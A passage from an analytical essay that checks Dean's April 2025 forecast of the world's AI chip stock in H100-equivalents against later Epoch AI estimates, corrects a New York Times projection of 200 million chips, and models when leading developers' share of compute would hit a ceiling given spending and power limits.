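Dean multiplied two annual growth rates to get about 2.2-fold a year: 1.65-fold for the quantity of chips, which packaging and memory would limit, and 1.35-fold for the computing speed of a given area of chip. His unit multiplies speed by bit width, but he rates Nvidia's B200 at about 2.5 H100s, so his figures are close enough to Epoch AI's H100e to compare.

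| End of year | Dean, April 2025 (million H100e) | Later estimates (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | 50–55 |
| 2027 | 100 | 125–140 |

The later figure for 2023 is the sum of the rows in Epoch AI's sales table, and the one for 2024 follows from Epoch AI's finding that the stock tripled in 2025. The last two are projections that assume about 2.5-fold growth.

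Dean's starting stock was clearly too high. He assumed that the world already had 2 million H100e before 2023, equivalent to more than 6 million A100s. Nvidia sold only about 730,000 A100s and A800s in 2022, by Epoch AI's count. The sales table leaves out earlier chips and some designers, but those omissions are unlikely to account for the gap.

Dean also put 2023 sales at 2 million H100e, against 1.3 million in the table. The two figures for Nvidia are close, at 1.2 and 1.1 million. Most of the rest of Dean's total was Google's TPUs, for which Epoch AI has only 0.19 million. His estimate of 5 million H100e sold in 2024 almost exactly matches what the later data imply, so the excess in his estimate of the stock at the end of that year came from chips sold before 2024.

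He expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but it tripled, and this underestimate nearly cancelled the first error. If he had started from the better figure of 6.7 million and kept his growth rates, he would have projected 14 million for the end of 2025, which is further from the actual total than the 18 million he published.

For 2026, at least, he was right about the quantity of chips, since analysts' packaging figures match the 1.65-fold growth he forecast. But he probably underestimated the growth in computing capacity per wafer, which he expected to be 1.35-fold.

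If current growth continues, the world will reach 100 million H100e between late August and early October 2027, three or four months before the date he forecast. That is a good result for a forecast made in April 2025, though it is partly due to luck.

Two other parts of the forecast fit less well. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on his work, puts them at about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026. He also expected them to cost $600 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs projects 70% more AI investment for that year, though its measure is broader. The capacity customers added was probably only 20% to 45% more than he forecast, so a forecaster who had known the true spending and used Dean's prices would have overestimated the number of chips.

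The training runs are the weakest part. Dean derived the number of chips in each run from the world total:

chips = world stock × leading company's share × share used for training

For a training run from July 2025 to February 2026, he assumed a world total of 18 million H100e, with the leading company holding 9% and using 40% of its share for the run. This gives 648,000 H100e, which would perform about 4 × 10^27 operations at 30% utilisation. The first two assumptions were close. At the end of 2025, 16 million H100e were probably running, and OpenAI had about 1.74 million, or 11%.

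The result still looks far too large. AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), judged that compute growth was mostly on pace but that no leading company had yet trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5. It stressed that its uncertainty was extremely wide. GPT-4.5's training took perhaps 1 to 5 × 10^26 operations, based on the number of chips that Epoch AI thinks it used and the length of the run. Dean's run would be 8 to 37 times as large. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models of 2026 took under 10^26 operations also suggests that the estimate is too large. The world total behind the estimate was nearly correct, but the error came from the share of a company's chips assumed to go to one model.

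### The press projection of 200 million chips

Around August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues gave a simpler version of the world total in The New York Times. Citing estimates from Epoch AI, they reported that the world had about 20 million AI chips and that this number would double roughly every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028.

The three numbers are consistent only if the stock was 20 million in the summer of 2026. Growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings, or 30 months, so growth from August 2026 would reach 200 million in early 2029. But the stock was 20 million at the end of 2025 and had probably reached about 37 million by August 2026. Doubling every nine months from the end of 2025 gives 320 million by the end of 2028. The projection is therefore too low by a factor of 1.6 on its own assumptions, and the world would pass 200 million about six months earlier,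 around July 2028.

The forecast of 200 million is still plausible if growth slows, since it matches growth of about 2.15-fold a year from the end of 2025. Satariano and colleagues attribute the figure to Epoch AI, whose projection may include a slowdown that the article doesn't mention. In that case, the nine-month doubling time describes recent growth, not growth through 2028.

The article also mistakenly calls the units "chips", although it later explains the H100-equivalent. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so 200 million H100e would be 80 million GB300s, or even fewer of the faster chips that companies will be buying by 2028. A reader who took "chips" literally and multiplied 200 million by the $43,000 price of a B300 would get $8.6 trillion, but 80 million chips at that price would cost $3.4 trillion.

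### When the largest developers run out of room

OpenAI and Anthropic can expand faster than the world's stock only by taking a larger share of it. If they start with a share s, and their capacity grows f-fold a year while the world's grows g-fold, then after t years they hold:

share = s × (f ÷ g)^t

In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies together start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their own each year while the world's triples. Their share rises by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years, and reaches 80% within five. A few months later it would reach 100%, and their capacity could then grow no faster than the world's, whatever their revenue.

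Errors in the total matter most when forecasting the date of the ceiling. A twofold error in the world's stock moves that date by 2.4 years, because the share takes that long to double, but moves an ordinary date by only nine months, the time the stock takes to double. The lag between sale and use also affects the share. If chips take two quarters to come into use, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025 were 15% of all the chips sold but 24% of those running.

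The table shows how many years the share takes to reach 80%. The 38% in the last row is the share of all five frontier developers that Epoch AI tracks, assuming a one-quarter lag.

| Starting share | Developers 4-fold, world 3-fold | Developers 4-fold, world 2.6-fold | Developers 3-fold, world 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.8 | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| 24% | 4.2 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
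| 38% (five developers) | 2.6 | 1.7 | 5.2 |

At the world's measured growth rate for the year to mid-2026 (middle column), the two companies reach the ceiling sooner, in 2029. In the right-hand column, they don't reach it until the 2030s. Growth rates therefore matter even more than the starting share. Five developers cannot all quadruple their computing capacity each year for even two years from the end of 2025 unless the world's supply grows faster.

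So far the two leaders seem to be growing their capacity faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. If both companies quadrupled their capacity during 2026, they would end the year with about 11.7 million H100e, or 28% of the 42 million that would then be running worldwide, up from 18% a year earlier.

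Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has also forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Twelve gigawatts would support 15 million H100e at the efficiency of GB200s, or 22 million if the capacity OpenAI gets from a gigawatt keeps improving by 40% a year. That range would be 14% to 21% of the world's running chips. Dean expected the leading company to have 15% to 20% at the end of 2027.

In practice the ceiling is lower than 100% and less abrupt than in the formula. About 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to China, according to Epoch AI, and American developers can't easily rent it. Cloud companies have promised much of the rest to other customers under long contracts. Developers would first notice the limit as higher prices, and the hourly price of a GPU had already risen about 30% by May 2026.

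Once the leaders hold most of the chips, they can keep quadrupling their computing capacity each year only if the whole industry does the same. With chips improving by 49% a year in performance per dollar, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold each year. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029, or 6% to 7% of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Without that, it still doesn't expect progress to stop, since even flat spending would keep adding chips, and developers can train new models on the hardware they have.

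Single training runs are approaching the same limit much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power used for frontier runs grows 2.4-fold a year, while the stock of Nvidia chips has grown 2.3-fold a year. At those rates, a run's share of the stock takes about 16 years to double. Developers have also been training for longer, but runs of more than a year are unlikely under current conditions. Once runs stop getting longer, larger ones will need more chips at once.

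### Whether algorithms, spending or power matter more

Some forecasters think the number of chips is a secondary question. AI Futures Project writes that most of its uncertainty about AI timelines concerns what capability a given amount of compute will produce. Its own record supports this, since predicting compute growth well was not enough to predict AI progress. Compute growth in 2025 was mostly on pace with *AI 2027*, but progress across all the forecast's quantitative measures ran at roughly 65% of the predicted speed.

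Better algorithms also reduce the effect of a wrong total on forecasts. If, for example, algorithms make each operation three times as useful every year while the number of chips grows 2.5-fold, effective capacity grows 7.5-fold a year and doubles about every four months. A twofold error in the stock of chips then shifts the forecast date of a given capability by about four months, instead of the nine it would be if only the number of chips grew. An error of similar size in the rate of algorithmic progress would matter more, and nobody measures that rate as directly as chip sales.

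Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* takes the opposite position. It calls compute scaling the key to progress and argues that algorithms and data matter mainly because they make it possible to use more compute. Algorithmic progress also depends on chips, because researchers need them to test their ideas. Dean expects experiments to rise from 4% of the leading company's compute in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, because automated researchers would produce ideas faster than anyone could test them. If that is right, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

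Still, the evidence from 2026 favours the algorithmic side on one point. Anthropic advanced the frontier with some fairly small training runs, so the world's stock of computing hardware did not limit the initial training of those models. The size of that stock is a better guide to how many people and companies can use AI, and to how much research developers can do, than to when a particular breakthrough will happen.

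Spending on chips makes the total grow, and for distant targets it matters more than the starting stock. If spending stopped rising after 2026 and only price-performance improved, the world would reach one billion H100e in early 2033, almost three years later than at steady 2.5-fold growth.

There was no sign of such a halt in late 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had capital expenditures of $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier, and that analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI had assumed about 70% growth when it projected the developers' shares. If spending on chips rose as fast as the total, and each dollar bought 30% to 49% more performance, sales of computing capacity would grow 2.8- to 3.2-fold. The actual figure is probably lower, because companies pay for land and buildings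 in advance and memory has become more expensive.

The companies' funding is less secure than it was, however. In June Epoch AI projected that the five companies' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. By then four of the five, all but Microsoft, were spending more than their operations brought in, according to Understanding AI. Further growth depends partly on investors, who could change their minds within months, too quickly for any estimate of the chip stock to reflect.

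Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that annual growth will slow from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It projects about 370 gigawatts of AI data centres. Five years of growth slowing steadily between those rates would turn 30 gigawatts into about 376, so the rates appear to describe power. They are not directly comparable with rates in H100e, which also include gains in efficiency.

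If computing speed per watt improves by 26% to 34% a year, that path reaches one billion H100e between late 2030 and mid-2031. Constant 2.5-fold growth reaches that total in April 2030. The slowdown therefore delays the date by 7 to 15 months, about as much as the date shifts depending on which of the two published growth rates is used. It makes little difference to forecasts for 2027.

Electricity could stop an individual project much sooner. Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. That is only 1% to 4% of the 370 gigawatts in Europe 2031's forecast, but a developer would need it at one site or a few linked ones. If the local grid could not supply it, a plentiful world supply of chips would not help. If power ran short more widely, the lag between selling chips and running them would grow, and a total based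 on sales would increasingly overstate what developers could use.
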